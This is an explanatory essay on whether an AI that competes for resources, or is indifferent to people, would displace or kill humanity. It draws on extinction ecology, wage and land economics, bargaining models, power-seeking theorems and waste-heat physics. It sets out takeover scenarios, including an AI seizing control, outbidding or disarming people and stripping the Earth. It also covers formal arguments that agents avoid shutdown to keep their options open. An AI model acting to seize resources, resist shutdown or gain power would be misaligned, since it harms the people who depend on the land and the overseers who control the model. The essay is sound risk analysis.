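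Incidental killing needs none of these conditions. Deer that eat tree seedlings can reduce the number of birds nesting in a wood without competing with them or gaining from their decline. To kill people this way, an AI would only have to change the places they depend on, over a large enough area, and not care enough to stop. A data centre can keep running after the fields around it have gone, whereas goats go hungry as they strip an island of plants.

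## Human expansion as a case of resource competition

People have changed more habitat than any other animal. They wanted land, timber and water, and were mostly not hostile to the species already living there. That makes humanity the closest precedent for a powerful AI that competes for resources. Rollo writes in *Growth Mania and the AI Extinction Threat* that the human search for materials and energy has driven many species to the brink of extinction, and that an AI's search for the same things "could push us to the margins."

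Sax and Gaines counted habitat loss separately from competition, so their count of extinctions caused by competition leaves out humans as competitors. Yet a farmer who clears a forest takes land that the forest's animals need, which is effectively exploitative competition. Sax and Gaines's low count is therefore weak evidence about the danger from a competitor far more capable than its rivals.

### How much people take

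In 2023, farms and pastures covered 48 million square kilometres, more than a third of the world's land, according to *Land statistics 2001–2023* (2025) from the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization. The research website Our World in Data estimates that agriculture takes up 44 per cent of habitable land, which excludes glaciers, deserts and other barren ground.

The share is higher with forestry and rough grazing included. *A global land-use data cube 1992–2020* (Matej, Weidinger and colleagues, 2025) combines satellite maps with national statistics, and its figures for areas in human use in 2020 add up to about 64 per cent of the land. Towns, roads and other built-up land made up about 1 per cent. The land not in human use was wilderness, some of it too cold or dry for much to grow.

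Nearly all land animals eat plants or something that eats plants, so plant growth is a better measure than land area of what people leave for other species. Matej and colleagues estimated how much the world's vegetation would grow each year if nobody used the land. In 2020, people removed 19 per cent of that potential growth by harvesting plants or converting land to uses where less grows. The share was 15 per cent on grazing land and 68 per cent on cropland, so species that lived where crops now grow have lost far more than the average.

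The division of weight among the world's mammals has shifted even more. *The global biomass of mammals since 1850* (Greenspoon et al., 2025) estimates that wild mammals weighed about 200 million tonnes in the 1850s, roughly as much as people and their domesticated mammals. People and domesticated mammals now weigh about 1,100 million tonnes. The Weizmann Institute, where Greenspoon works, puts wild mammals now at 60 million tonnes, or about 5 per cent of the total.

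The total mass of people and livestock grew by some 900 million tonnes while that of wild mammals fell by about 140 million, so most of the growth can't have come directly from taking wild mammals' food. Farmers made the land produce more food, partly with irrigation and fertiliser, and wild mammals still had less. A capable AI might likewise produce far more energy than people do now and leave people with less of it.

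Human demand for land may be levelling off. Between 2001 and 2023, cropland grew by 78 million hectares, about the area of Turkey, but pasture shrank by more, so the world's agricultural land fell by 2 per cent. People can eat only so much, but an AI's demand for energy or computing power might have no similar limit.

### How building on land removes a species

The Xerces blue was a small butterfly that lived on the coastal sand dunes of San Francisco. Its caterpillars fed on low plants that grew there, such as lupine and deerweed. As the city spread, builders levelled the dunes and covered them with streets and houses, and the butterfly lost the plants on which it laid its eggs. The remaining colonies were small and isolated, so if one died out in a bad year, no butterflies could arrive from nearby to replace it. The butterfly was last seen in the early 1940s.

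The builders were not hostile to the butterfly, and would have laid the same streets if it had never existed. Competitors often leave land that doesn't suit them to their rivals, but the builders altered the loose sand to make it suitable for houses. Habitat loss may not have been the only cause, because Argentine ants had also invaded the area and may have displaced the native ants that tended the caterpillars.

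A species can lose much of its population to land use without dying out. *Extreme Wildlife Declines and Concurrent Increase in Livestock Numbers in Kenya* reports that between 1977 and 2016, the number of sheep and goats on Kenya's rangelands rose by 76 per cent, while 18 common wild species declined by an average of 68 per cent. Livestock eat many of the same plants as the wild animals, but the timing alone doesn't prove that livestock caused the declines. Wild species with quite different diets declined too, and cattle numbers fell by 25 per cent.

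### Why extinction lists blame invaders

Davis knew of no US state in which introduced plants had eliminated a native plant, and he called habitat loss the main cause of extinctions in most areas. This appears to conflict with the 2017 Red List, which included alien species among the causes for 261 of 782 extinct animal species (33 per cent), compared with 19 per cent for hunting and harvesting. Alien species were also the most frequently listed cause for plants, at 25 per cent, followed by harvesting at 24 per cent and agriculture at 20 per cent.

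Some of this comes from how the Red List divides up the causes. Alien species fall under one heading, whereas habitat loss is spread over separate headings for agriculture, housing, mining and roads, and logging counts as harvesting. We can't add the percentages because one extinction can have several causes. The list also gave no cause for 461 of the 935 extinct plants and animals.

Geography matters more. Butler Nature's *What new extinction data reveal about the state of life on Earth* (2025) describes Kristen Saban and John Wiens's analysis of 912 species that died out over the past 500 years. Nearly two-thirds lived on islands. On continents, three-quarters of the extinctions were in fresh water, where species are often as confined as they are on islands.

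Wiens and Saban (2025), in *Recent extinctions of plant and animal genera are rare, localized, and decelerated*, found an even stronger pattern among genera, or groups of closely related species. Of the 102 genera they counted as having died out since 1500, 76 per cent had lived only on islands, compared with about 20 per cent of all plant and animal species. Invasive species are the main cause of extinction on islands, while on the mainland, habitat loss and overexploitation (taking plants or animals faster than they can reproduce) matter as much or more.

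Davis and the Red List can therefore both be right. Most recorded extinctions happened on islands, where invaders did the most damage, but most of the world's land is on continents. The mainland evidence is more relevant to a worldwide competitor that can operate on continents, and the main dangers there have been people taking land and animals.

Stolte (2025), in *Extinction rates have slowed across many plant and animal groups, study shows*, reports that Saban and Wiens also examined the threat levels of 163,000 species. Most extinct species were molluscs and vertebrates that invasive species had wiped out on islands, whereas most threatened species today live on the mainland and face habitat destruction.

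Other assessments broadly agree. Pyšek and colleagues report that IPBES ranked invasive species fifth by worldwide impact among the direct causes of change in nature, behind changes in land and sea use, direct exploitation, climate change and pollution. Farming has become a leading threat on islands too. *Global patterns and drivers of extinction risk in island endemic terrestrial vertebrates* lists agriculture, the harvesting of wild species and invasive species as the most common threats to vertebrates found only on islands, though invasive species remain the main threat to the birds, mammals and reptiles among them.

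A threatened species may still survive, however. Wiens told Stolte that extinction rates peaked many decades ago, and that past extinctions don't reflect current and future threats. If many mainland species will eventually die out because of habitat they have already lost, which is called an extinction debt, then competition is more deadly than it looks so far. But if most of them persist in small numbers, the claim that competitors seldom cause extinction will have held in its hardest test, despite enormous declines in those species.

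### How much of the damage was hunting

People have also killed animals for food, hides and oil, which isn't competition for land. Our World in Data estimates that the total weight of land mammals fell from about 120 million tonnes 100,000 years ago to 90 million tonnes 10,000 years ago. Farming had barely begun by then, so it can't explain the loss. Hunting and changes in climate are the main suspected causes. The figures are uncertain, and according to *Underrated past herbivore densities could lead to misoriented sustainability policies*, people who cite such estimates have largely ignored that uncertainty.

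Species counts support the same conclusion. According to *The past and future human impact on mammalian diversity*, at least 351 mammal species have died out in the past 126,000 years, only 80 of them known from historical reports since 1500. Matthews (2026), in *Emergent patterns of island biodiversity*, adds that people had already caused many extinctions on islands before 1500, the Red List's starting point, and that larger species suffered disproportionately. Large animals attract hunters and usually breed slowly, so hunting could explain much of that pattern.

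Hunting is easier to separate from land use at sea, because whales don't lose their habitat to farms. Greenspoon and colleagues estimate that the total weight of wild marine mammals has fallen by about 70 per cent since the 1850s, despite a moderate recovery in recent decades. Only about 2 per cent of marine mammal species are recorded as having gone extinct in that period. Whalers and sealers caused much of the decline by killing animals directly, so a low extinction count can mask heavy losses from killing as well as from competition.

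Whaling became less profitable as whales grew scarce, and governments later agreed to suspend commercial whaling. An AI that killed people only to get resources might likewise stop once finding the survivors took more resources than killing them would yield.

On land, humans often harmed other species through both hunting and competition. In the nineteenth century, hunters shot nearly all the American bison. Ranchers and farmers then occupied the prairie, and this competition for land is a large part of why the herds never returned to their former numbers. There is no reliable way to divide all human damage between hunting and competition, and the total overstates the damage from competition alone.

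### The "second species" argument

Some writers on AI risk rely on this human precedent without separating competition from killing. AI Impacts' *Second species argument for AI x-risk* lays out the argument that people dominate other animals mainly because of their superior cognitive abilities. If something with greater abilities appears, the argument goes, people will lose control over the future, and the future will lose most of its value. Proponents expect AI to become that second species. The computer scientist Stuart Russell calls the question of whether people could stay in charge "the gorilla problem". The philosopher Joe Carlsmith likes the argument as an intuition but calls it "very far from airtight logic."

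AI Impacts lists several objections. One is that elephants are much more intelligent than moths but don't seem to dominate them, so intelligence doesn't generally bring dominance. Another is that human power may come less from individual brains than from culture, which lets people store and share knowledge. This is probably correct, but it isn't very reassuring, because AI systems can also store and share knowledge, and developers can copy a trained system in full. The elephant example is a better objection because it shows that greater intelligence isn't enough without the means and a reason to take what the other species needs.

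Even if the argument succeeds, it shows that the dominated species would lose control, but that species might still survive. Wiens and Saban found that only 0.45 per cent of assessed genera had died out in five centuries of human expansion. Many species live where people have little use for the land, and some, such as rats and pigeons, do well around people.

People have also deliberately saved species. By 1987, only 27 California condors were left, all in captivity. A breeding programme that has cost tens of millions of dollars has since raised the number to more than 500. In the western forests, biologists have shot barred owls to save spotted owls. Wiens told Stolte that such efforts are one reason extinction rates have fallen.

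This kind of rescue happens because some people care about condors and owls. Without deliberate protection, the condor would probably have died out even though nobody wanted it gone. A resource-competing AI, by definition, has no such concern for people, and it is uncertain whether a real system would have enough to give up resources to spare them. The human record is therefore reassuring about an AI with at least a little concern for people, but much less so about one with none.

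People can anticipate a threat, store food, move, organise and bargain. The Xerces blue couldn't foresee the houses, look for other dunes or offer the builders anything for leaving some sand. People might also stop an AI before it became powerful enough to ignore them, which no animal had a chance to do with humans. These are good reasons to expect people to do better than other species in the same position.

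But human groups have lost land to stronger human groups despite having all these abilities. In 1868, the United States signed a treaty that reserved the Black Hills for the Sioux. After prospectors found gold there, the government took the hills in 1877. The Sioux had bargained successfully, but they couldn't enforce the treaty once the United States wanted the land more than it wanted peace. The Sioux survived as a people but kept much less land.

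### Horses after the motor vehicle

A population can also shrink because a more powerful group no longer has a use for it. The United States had about 26 million horses and mules in the late 1910s and about 3 million in 1960. Cars and lorries replaced horses in towns, and tractors replaced them on farms. American farmers had about 250,000 tractors in 1920 and more than 4.5 million by 1960.

Nobody set out to get rid of horses. Farmers bred fewer foals because working horses were no longer worth the cost of keeping them, and older horses died or were slaughtered for pet food, hides and glue. Few horses live beyond 30, so a steep fall in breeding could have eliminated most of them within a generation even without the slaughter.

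In the 1910s, about a quarter of American cropland went to feeding horses and mules. Replacing these animals saved labour and also freed that land for other uses. Horse numbers have since recovered to several million, largely because people enjoy riding them.

The comparison with people is imperfect, because owners decided how many horses to breed, while people decide for themselves whether to have children. An AI economy that no longer needed human workers wouldn't automatically control human births, but it could still affect how many people could afford to feed a family. Horses had no other means of support when their labour lost its value, but people own land, savings and shares in companies. They could live on those for as long as courts and governments upheld their claims and the income covered the price of food.

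## Economic models: whether people could still obtain food, land and energy

If courts still protect property after AI systems can do every job, an AI that competes for resources has to buy the land and electricity it uses, and nobody has to sell to it. It can still harm people by outbidding them, which is a form of exploitative competition. Full automation could also make food harder to afford by lowering people's earnings while raising food prices.

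### Comparative advantage and the value of an hour's work

Economists often answer fears of automation with the principle of comparative advantage. Two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at everything, because each can specialize in what it gives up the least to produce.

In an hour, a robot might be able to inspect 100 machine parts or pack 20 boxes, and a person might be able to inspect one part or pack two boxes. The robot gives up five inspections for each box it packs, and the person gives up half an inspection, so the person should pack and the robot should inspect. If they trade at three inspections a box, the person gets six inspections for an hour's packing, instead of the one they could do themselves in that time, and the robot's owner gets a box for three inspections instead of five.

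The usual reassurance is that, because of comparative advantage, people do better by trading than by not trading. *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* (Barnett, 2025) objects that the resulting wage can still be too low to live on. Suppose a person takes an hour to pack two boxes and a robot takes six minutes. If the robot costs $1 an hour, nobody would pay the person more than 10 cents for that hour. Someone who packs boxes for eight hours would then earn at most 80 cents, and if a day's food costs $3, that person goes hungry despite gaining from every trade.

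An hour of a robot's time might not be cheap, however. If there were few robots and each could earn $100 an hour inspecting parts, a person's hour would be worth up to $10. So the value of a person's work depends a lot on how scarce robots are.

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, models a whole economy with artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as the knowledge of how to turn computing power into any kind of useful work. In this economy, a worker's pay can't exceed the value of the computing power needed to do the same job. Pay stays above zero because computing power used to replace a worker can't be used for something else. But computing power keeps growing faster than the human workforce, so labour's share of total income falls towards zero. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs 10^16 to 10^18 operations a second and all the world's computers about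 10^21. Eight billion brains together perform at least 8 × 10^25, far more than today's computers, but in the long run computers might reach 10^54.

Some of this scarcity is already easing. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates in *Economic impact of AI* that the cost of a given level of AI performance on five benchmarks has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. It also estimates that the memory chips shipped through 2027 could run between 33 million and 171 million copies of frontier models at once, or billions of copies of efficient open models. The benchmarks cover maths, science and games of skill, so they provide little evidence about physical work such as packing boxes. A robot needs motors and hands as well as a model, and there is no reason to expect the motors and hands to get cheaper nearly as fast.

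Newer models of full automation disagree about what happens to pay. In *The Future of Work and Capital* (2025), wages approach zero as the stock of AI grows, so people can keep consuming only if someone transfers income to them. In Edhan and Hellman's *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026), more AI lowers labour income if AI substitutes easily for human work and raises it otherwise. Total labour income in their model can also shrink because jobs disappear, which could leave many people earning nothing even if average pay in the remaining jobs holds steady or rises.

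In a talk called *The economics of transformative AI*, the economist Anton Korinek expects wages to rise until automation passes some threshold and then collapse suddenly. While some essential work still needs people, each newly automated task leaves more machines and materials for the remaining tasks, so human labour stays scarce and valuable. After the threshold, it is no longer scarce. Restrepo gets a similar drop when software is what limits automation. Workers keep a premium until the last task that needs their skill is automated. If this is right, rising wages in the years before full automation would be weak evidence that people's incomes were safe.

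### When land is scarce

Restrepo also has a good argument that workers as a group wouldn't end up poorer. They could set up a zone without AGI, work there as before, and earn what they used to. In a competitive economy, wages outside the zone must be at least as high, or workers would move into it.

Restrepo says this works only if computing power and human skill are the only scarce resources. A zone that needs fields and electricity has to bid for them against the AI economy outside. He thinks the possible loss is limited, partly because AGI would also help expand the supply of land and energy. He adds that even if it didn't, combined income from wages and land rents would still rise. But a rise that came from land rents would benefit landowners without helping tenants buy food.

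Barnett makes the role of land explicit with a standard formula for total output:

Y = A × L^a × K^b × W^c, where a + b + c = 1.

L is labour (including AI workers), K is capital (such as factories and railways), W is land, and A is the level of technology. The wage is the extra output from one more worker. If labour and capital both grow by a factor of s while land and technology stay fixed, the wage is multiplied by s^(−c).

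If c is 0.1, a thousandfold expansion of labour and capital would halve the wage, a slower fall than talk of collapse suggests. The wage falls much faster if the number of AI workers grows but capital doesn't. With a at 0.6, a thousandfold increase in labour alone would cut it by 94 per cent. These exponents are illustrative, and the formula assumes that machinery can substitute for land fairly easily. Growing food with very little land is hard, so food could become scarce sooner.

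Better technology raises wages, and since the Industrial Revolution it has more than offset the effect of population growth. Barnett thinks it could do so again for many years after AGI arrives, but not forever, because productivity growth of 1 per cent a year for 30,000 years would multiply productivity by about 10^129. Once progress slows, he expects wages to fall to the cost of keeping a worker running. If all workers are human, that floor is the cost of food, because lower wages would kill workers and make labour scarce again. If AIs can do the same work on less energy, the floor is too low for people to survive on.

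Barnett estimates about a one in three chance that wages will fall below subsistence within 20 years, and two in three within 100. He calls these guesses. The 20-year figure must depend on AI workers multiplying faster than the factories and railways they use, because the argument about physical limits can't justify it.

### What a solar farm could pay for a field

Farms and pastures take up about 6,000 square metres per person. Poore and Nemecek (2018), in *Reducing food's environmental impacts through producers and consumers*, estimated that a world diet without animal products would need 76 per cent less farmland, which would reduce this to roughly 1,500 square metres.

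Those 1,500 square metres could be covered with solar panels. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's 2021 assessment estimated that sunlight at the earth's surface averages about 185 watts per square metre, counting nights and clouds, and sunny farmland gets 200 or more. Ordinary commercial panels turn about a fifth of that into electricity. At 200 watts per square metre, the plot would yield 60 kilowatts on average, or about 526,000 kilowatt-hours a year. At 5 cents a kilowatt-hour, in the range of recent American wholesale prices, the electricity would be worth about $26,000 a year.

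Most of that would pay for the panels. They would produce about 300 kilowatts in full sun, so if installation costs $1 per watt, the total is $300,000. Repaying this over 30 years at 5 per cent interest would take about $19,500 a year, leaving less than $7,000 for maintenance and the landowner. Real solar farms also leave gaps between rows of panels, so they earn less per square metre of ground. Britain gets roughly half as much sunlight, so panels there would lose money at these prices. A large increase in solar power would also lower the price of electricity.

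Wheat on the same plot, at 3.5 tonnes a hectare and $200 a tonne, brings in about $105 a year before the farmer's costs. So the solar farm could outbid the farmer even if the $7,000 figure were ten times too high. Solar farms haven't replaced the world's wheat fields because demand for electricity is limited, and AI still accounts for only a small part of it. An AI economy would also have good reason to build in deserts first, since they are sunnier and much cheaper than most farmland. The food supply would come under pressure only if demand for electricity kept growing after the best empty land was used up, or if transmitting electricity from the desert cost too much.

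Under those conditions, though, income would fall far short of food prices. The person who packs boxes for 10 cents an hour would earn $200 for 2,000 hours of work a year. Keeping 1,500 square metres in crops would mean paying the landowner as much as the solar farm would, perhaps several thousand dollars a year.

In 2017, Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz described a contest for resources between people and AI systems that people don't own and that act for themselves. They compared how each side turns resources into more of its own kind. The way people turn food and housing into future people barely changes, while computing power per dollar had been doubling roughly every two years. In their model, people therefore lose in the long run unless someone intervenes. This resembles the R* rule in ecology, by which the competitor that can persist on the lowest level of a shared resource displaces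 the others.

Korinek and Stiglitz expected competition from AIs to look harmless at first, because early AIs would mostly need things like silicon, which people have little use for. People would also gain a great deal from trading with them. Later, the AIs would bid up the price of land and energy until people had to consume less. The human population could then shrink even if few people starved, because couples who couldn't afford enough space and education for the children they wanted might have too few to replace themselves. This is the most plausible way for a law-abiding competitor to reduce the number of people to very few, and it would take generations, leaving a long time to notice and respond.

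### Living on something other than wages

*Life after work* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) argues that wages may collapse below subsistence while most people become much better off, because they also have income from investments. All three work at Mechanize, a company that wants to automate labour, so they have a commercial interest in the answer, but the economics is sound. People who hold shares in the companies that own the machines get richer as the machines multiply, while people with neither shares nor land get nothing from them.

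Land protects its owner more directly. A family with its own 1,500 square metres can eat what it grows however high nearby rents are, unless it has to pay a tax based on the land's market value. But Korinek and Stiglitz expected people to sell their land too readily, because people may be less patient than AIs, and because AIs could earn more from the land and so offer more for it. They suggested limiting people's ability to sell land to AIs and giving people permanent rights to a supply of energy, which would create a kind of human "reservation". In ecological terms, this would be a refuge from a competitor, and it would exist only because the law kept AIs out.

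Governments could also tax the rent and share the revenue. A tax on land rent doesn't reduce the amount of land, so it does little harm to the economy. Restrepo suggests a universal income, or treating computing power as a public resource and distributing the returns.

Feeding eight billion people on 1,500 square metres each would take 12 million square kilometres, a quarter of today's farms and pastures. At $7,000 a plot, the annual cost would be about $56 trillion, around half of the world's present output. An economy large enough to need all that land for solar panels could presumably afford it. Barnett's forecast is about wages, and he says dividends, welfare or charity could keep people fed.

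These remedies all need a government that keeps enforcing them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies and states have served people partly because they needed people to work, pay taxes and fight. Once AI does those things better, a government has less to lose by ignoring its citizens, and a company has less reason to make what they want. These losses of influence reinforce one another, since companies that have grown rich on AI can use the money to shape laws and public opinion. This can happen without any AI seizing power or even wanting it, because people hand over one decision after another when anyone who refuses falls behind. If they later want the decisions back, they may have no way to get them.

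Edhan and Hellman describe one way the dependence could end. Workers' savings now help pay for new machines, so automation that impoverished workers could cut off some of its own funding. They define "automation breakaway" as the point where income from machines and AI is enough by itself to finance further automation. In their model, investors who see this coming can start relying less on workers' savings even while those savings are still useful.

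Competition between states could also erode the transfers. *Our Evolutionary Past Can Teach Us about AI's Future*, a 2023 opinion piece in Scientific American, describes two hypothetical states run by AI, in which people no longer contribute much to the economy. One state is devoted to meeting its people's every need. The other spends less on its people and more on resources and technology, so it grows stronger and might take over the first. The stronger state might eventually "dispense with its humans altogether".

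People might still live on property and transfers without doing much paid work, as pensioners do, and a rich state might be able to afford this without falling far behind. But pensioners also vote, have working children, and live among people who expect to grow old. Voters who saw the change coming could entrench their claims while officials still needed them, which is a strong reason to do it early. It's hard to say how much those claims would protect people once no humans were enforcing them.

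### If nobody can enforce the law

*Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (Thompson, 2026) models an AI that cares nothing for people and wants the zinc they own to make paperclips. If a government can punish theft and finds it worthwhile to do so, the AI buys the zinc. Thompson then makes the AI too strong to punish, and still finds reasons for it not to take everything.

If other AIs of similar strength are nearby, people can flee to one that takes less, so each AI has a reason to take only part of what its own people have. If there is only one AI and people have nowhere to go, it has a different reason to hold back, which Thompson draws from Mancur Olson's work on dictators. People who lose everything stop producing much, so a ruler who expects to stay in power gains more by taxing them than by taking all they have.

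The arithmetic is the same in both cases. Let S be what the AI gets by taking everything in the first year, s what it gets each year after that, and T what it gets every year from a moderate tax. The number δ, between 0 and 1, measures how much it values next year's income relative to this year's. The AI chooses the tax if

δ(S − s) ≥ S − T.

Suppose that seizing everything would give the AI 100 in the first year (S) and 5 in each later year (s), while taxing would give it 30 every year (T). The AI taxes if it values next year's income at 74 per cent or more of this year's. Thompson expects a system with no natural lifespan to be at least that patient. Some safety researchers have proposed building AIs to care only about the short term, as a way to stop them seeking power, but he warns that this could encourage a powerful AI to seize what it can.

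His bleakest case is an AI that gets only one chance to take anything. People can then refuse to produce more than they need to live on, which leaves little to steal. An AI that wants more zinc therefore has to pay in advance. If it isn't patient enough to wait for delivery, it ignores people and leaves them at subsistence.

People survive in all of these outcomes, but none is pleasant, and Thompson accepts that the lone AI could be a slave-owner. He concludes that the worst outcome can happen only if people can't punish the AI, they can't leave, and the AI doesn't care about the future.

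That conclusion depends on human output being worth something to the AI, and specifically on T being larger than s. Thompson assumes this, because in his model the AI takes what people make. Suppose instead that the AI wants the land people occupy, and that removing them lets it build panels that yield 50 a year. Taking everything then yields 100 in the first year and 50 in every later year, while the tax yields 30 a year. Since taking everything yields more every year, it is the better choice for the AI however patient it is.

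Thompson defends the value of human output in a footnote, arguing that even an AI better at everything would want people to do routine work, because its own processing power has better uses, such as interstellar engineering. Like the earlier arguments from comparative advantage, this shows that human work has some value, but not that it is worth more than the land that feeds the worker. In the earlier examples, the worker produced $200 a year on land worth several thousand.

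Fleeing would fail for the same reason. A rival AI would take in refugees if it gained more from them than it used to support them, but otherwise it would have no reason to give them room. Refusing to work wouldn't hurt an AI that didn't need the work. The idea of an AI "ignoring" people who live at subsistence assumes that it has no use for the land they live off.

At the end of the paper, Thompson considers an AI that needs no human inputs. He thinks it would have little reason to steal but might do great harm as a side effect, for instance through pollution. People could then pay it to stop, and the worse the harm, the more they would be willing to pay. But because the AI is assumed to be self-sufficient, people may have nothing it wants. His model is most convincing for the period when AIs are already strong but still rely on people for work they can't easily replace, and much less reassuring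 after that.

### Whether an AI would rather settle than fight

Barnett has argued in online debates that a misaligned AI would probably prefer a deal to a war, because fighting destroys things that both sides value and some bargain would usually leave both better off. He also argues that AIs could become far richer than people just by working and trading, and that weak humans would pose too little threat to be worth killing. He thinks AIs would have their own reasons to respect property, since an AI that helped to rob people would weaken the rules that protect it from other AIs, including newer ones that will one day make it obsolete.

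This is a serious argument, and it would apply especially well to a world with many AIs of similar strength. Its main weakness is that an AI has no selfish reason to concede more than it would lose in a war. If killing everyone would lose it the equivalent in value of 1 per cent of the world's land, it would offer at most that much land, or about 1.3 million square kilometres. At 1,500 square metres per person, that would feed roughly 870 million people. The other seven billion would need another source of food, so a deal that both sides preferred to war could still leave most of humanity hungry.

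Barnett answers that the universe is so large that even a tiny share could make every person rich. This might be true eventually, but early on the AI would have only the earth and its surroundings to build with, and people would still need food every year. Delay might also set back an AI that wanted to expand quickly, which would make it less generous when people most needed the land.

People could get better terms by making war more damaging to the AI, for example by arranging to destroy power stations if it broke the agreement. But this threat would give even an AI that had only wanted the land an instrumental reason to be hostile, because it could protect itself by disarming people or striking first.

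The AI may also struggle to make a promise that people can believe. If it grows stronger every year, a war that would use up 1 per cent of its resources today might use up almost none in ten years, and it could then demand new terms. Human groups have often faced this problem with stronger neighbours. Barnett's appeal to property rights helps here only if the AIs think that robbing people would set a precedent for robbing one another. They might just as easily respect only one another's property, as people did when they granted land titles to one another but not to the animals living there.

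### Mutualism

Species that help each other offer a more hopeful precedent. In the highlands of Ethiopia, wolves hunt rodents among herds of gelada monkeys and mostly leave the young geladas alone, though they could easily catch them. The wolves seem to do better by keeping the geladas calm and eating rodents. Differences in power don't rule out such arrangements. People could wipe out honeybees, but they breed them and treat them for disease because bees pollinate crops more cheaply than anything else does. An AI might likewise keep people for some service, or in case they became useful later.

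As long as AI depends on people, the biological cases support the mutualism that Richards and colleagues expected. But a partner is safe only while it provides something the other side can't get more cheaply elsewhere. American horses lost that safety when farmers bought tractors. If small robots could pollinate almond trees for less than the cost of renting hives, beekeepers would keep far fewer bees, even though they bore the bees no ill will.

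Mutualism also does more to keep a species numerous than to protect its individual members. Farmers have made cattle one of the most abundant large mammals on earth, but slaughter most of them young. An AI preserving some human ability for future use might need only a few thousand people, or just their recorded genomes.

Some people argue from the natural world that a much more capable AI would probably pay no attention to people, since most species ignore or avoid each other most of the time and people pay no attention to nearly all plankton. They also argue that an AI better able to kill would be better able to find resources elsewhere, so capability alone needn't make killing more likely. The second point is right, and an AI that could get its power more cheaply in space than on farmland might well go there. But the species that people ignore are weak evidence, because most of them live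 where people want nothing. The useful comparison is with species whose land people wanted, and they have fared much worse.

Scientific American notes that people need oxygen and food grown from living things, and machines don't. It raises the hope that machines might harvest the sun's energy elsewhere in the solar system and leave the earth to people. But the machines would start out on earth, where solar farms and wheat fields both need sunlit land.

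## Physical estimates and arguments: whether an indifferent AI would keep Earth habitable

Suppose an AI has taken control of the world, no court can restrain it, and it needs nothing people make and has no goals that involve them. Whether anyone survives then depends on what it does to the planet while pursuing its goals.

Soares (2023), in *But why would the AI kill us?*, argues that an indifferent AI would kill everyone. He doesn't expect it to go into space and leave the Earth to people, because it could mine the asteroids and strip the Earth as well. On his account, it would take anything on Earth that yields more resources than taking it uses up.

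An indifferent AI could burn living matter for energy. Soares recalled that burning a square metre of biosphere releases about ten times the energy that sunlight delivers to a square metre in a day, though he warned that he hadn't checked the figure in years. That is roughly right on land. Plants hold about 450 billion tonnes of carbon by Bar-On, Phillips and Milo's 2018 count, or about 6 kilograms of dry matter per square metre of land, and burning that would release about as much energy as a week of sunlight. Burning all of the plants would release enough energy to run the present human economy for about 27 years. The Sun gives off that much in less than a ten-thousandth of a second, so the biosphere would be worth burning mainly in the early years, before the AI had much power in space.

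Sunlight is a much bigger resource. If the AI surrounded the Sun with solar collectors (a Dyson sphere), Earth would freeze in their shade. Soares also expects the AI to kill people to stop them from building a rival, but that would be instrumental hostility rather than a side effect of its resource use.

In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky estimates how much sunlight an AI would lose by leaving a gap in its solar collectors for Earth. Earth intercepts about 4.5 × 10^-10 of the Sun's light, so the AI would lose that fraction. He compares this to asking Bernard Arnault, then worth $170 billion, for $77, which Arnault would refuse even though he would never miss the money.

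The comparison is a little unfair, because Arnault would face billions of similar requests if he said yes, while the AI would have only one inhabited planet to spare. But it does show that being able to spare something easily isn't in itself a reason to give it up, so the AI would need some reason to want Earth to keep getting sunlight.

### What the formal results prove

Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) modeled this reasoning mathematically in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*. They divide the universe into regions, and the agent can act in any of them, using up some resources and producing others. The agent is indifferent to one region, meaning that nothing that happens there counts for or against its goal. They prove that if the agent can get more resources from that region than it spends there, and can put the surplus to use elsewhere, then every optimal plan interferes with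 the region.

For example, if clearing a valley takes 10 units of energy and yields 12, the agent clears it, even if it already gets a million units from the Sun. But the result applies only to a completely indifferent agent. One that valued leaving the valley alone at 3 units would not clear it for a net gain of 2. The proof also doesn't show that people in the valley would die, since removing a single rock counts as interference.

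*Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021) examines how many goals would lead an agent to keep its options open. In a simple case, an agent can either shut down or stay on and choose among three further outcomes. Shutdown comes first in only a quarter of the possible rankings of these four outcomes, so in the other three-quarters the agent does better by staying on. The paper proves theorems that extend this counting argument to more complicated environments. When one choice keeps open more outcomes than another, and the outcomes are similar in structure, most ways of assigning rewards favour the choice with more options.

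However, developers don't choose an AI's rewards at random. Training makes some goals far more likely than others, and it may not produce an agent that maximises any reward. Turner has since warned against using the power-seeking theorems to predict how trained systems will behave. David Thorstad (2024) argues in *What Power-Seeking Theorems Do Not Show* that the leading theorems don't establish that AI agents would disempower humanity.

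J. Dmitri Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, found that agents with randomly chosen desires lean towards choices that leave less to chance, preserve their desires and give them more choices later. He found no general lean towards acquiring resources. Christian Tarsney (2025), in *Will Artificial Agents Pursue Power by Default?*, finds some truth in the claim that power is useful for most goals, but thinks it often predicts little, because we can't always tell which option gives an agent more power without knowing what it wants. He thinks it predicts more for agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power.

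An AI that has already taken over fits that exception. These criticisms therefore weaken the case that an AI would try to take over more than the case that it would keep gathering resources afterward. But it could gather nearly all the resources within reach and still spare the Earth, so the question is how much it would give up by doing so.

### How waste heat would warm the Earth

Almost all the energy that people use ends up as heat. If it comes from fusion or fossil fuels, this heat is extra to what the Sun provides, and the Earth warms until it radiates the surplus into space. Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, calculate the warming from a simple balance of energy in and energy out:

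ΔT = T × [(1 + Q/H)^(1/4) − 1]

T is the present surface temperature, about 288 kelvin, Q is the heat from energy use, and H is the sunlight Earth absorbs. The fourth root appears because a warm body radiates in proportion to the fourth power of its temperature, so a little warming sheds a lot of heat.

Earth absorbs about 1.2 × 10^17 watts of sunlight, and humanity uses about 2 × 10^13 watts, less than 0.02 per cent of that. Averaged over the planet's surface, human waste heat is 0.04 watts per square metre, negligible compared with the 2.7 watts from greenhouse gases. If energy use grew to 1 per cent of absorbed sunlight, waste heat would be 2.4 watts per square metre, nearly as much as greenhouse gases add now.

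| Energy use as a share of absorbed sunlight | Warming before feedbacks | Years at 3% growth | Years at 15% growth | Years if use doubles yearly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.7 °C | 139 | 29 | 6 |
| 10% | 7 °C | 216 | 46 | 9 |
| 18% | 12 °C | 236 | 50 | 10 |
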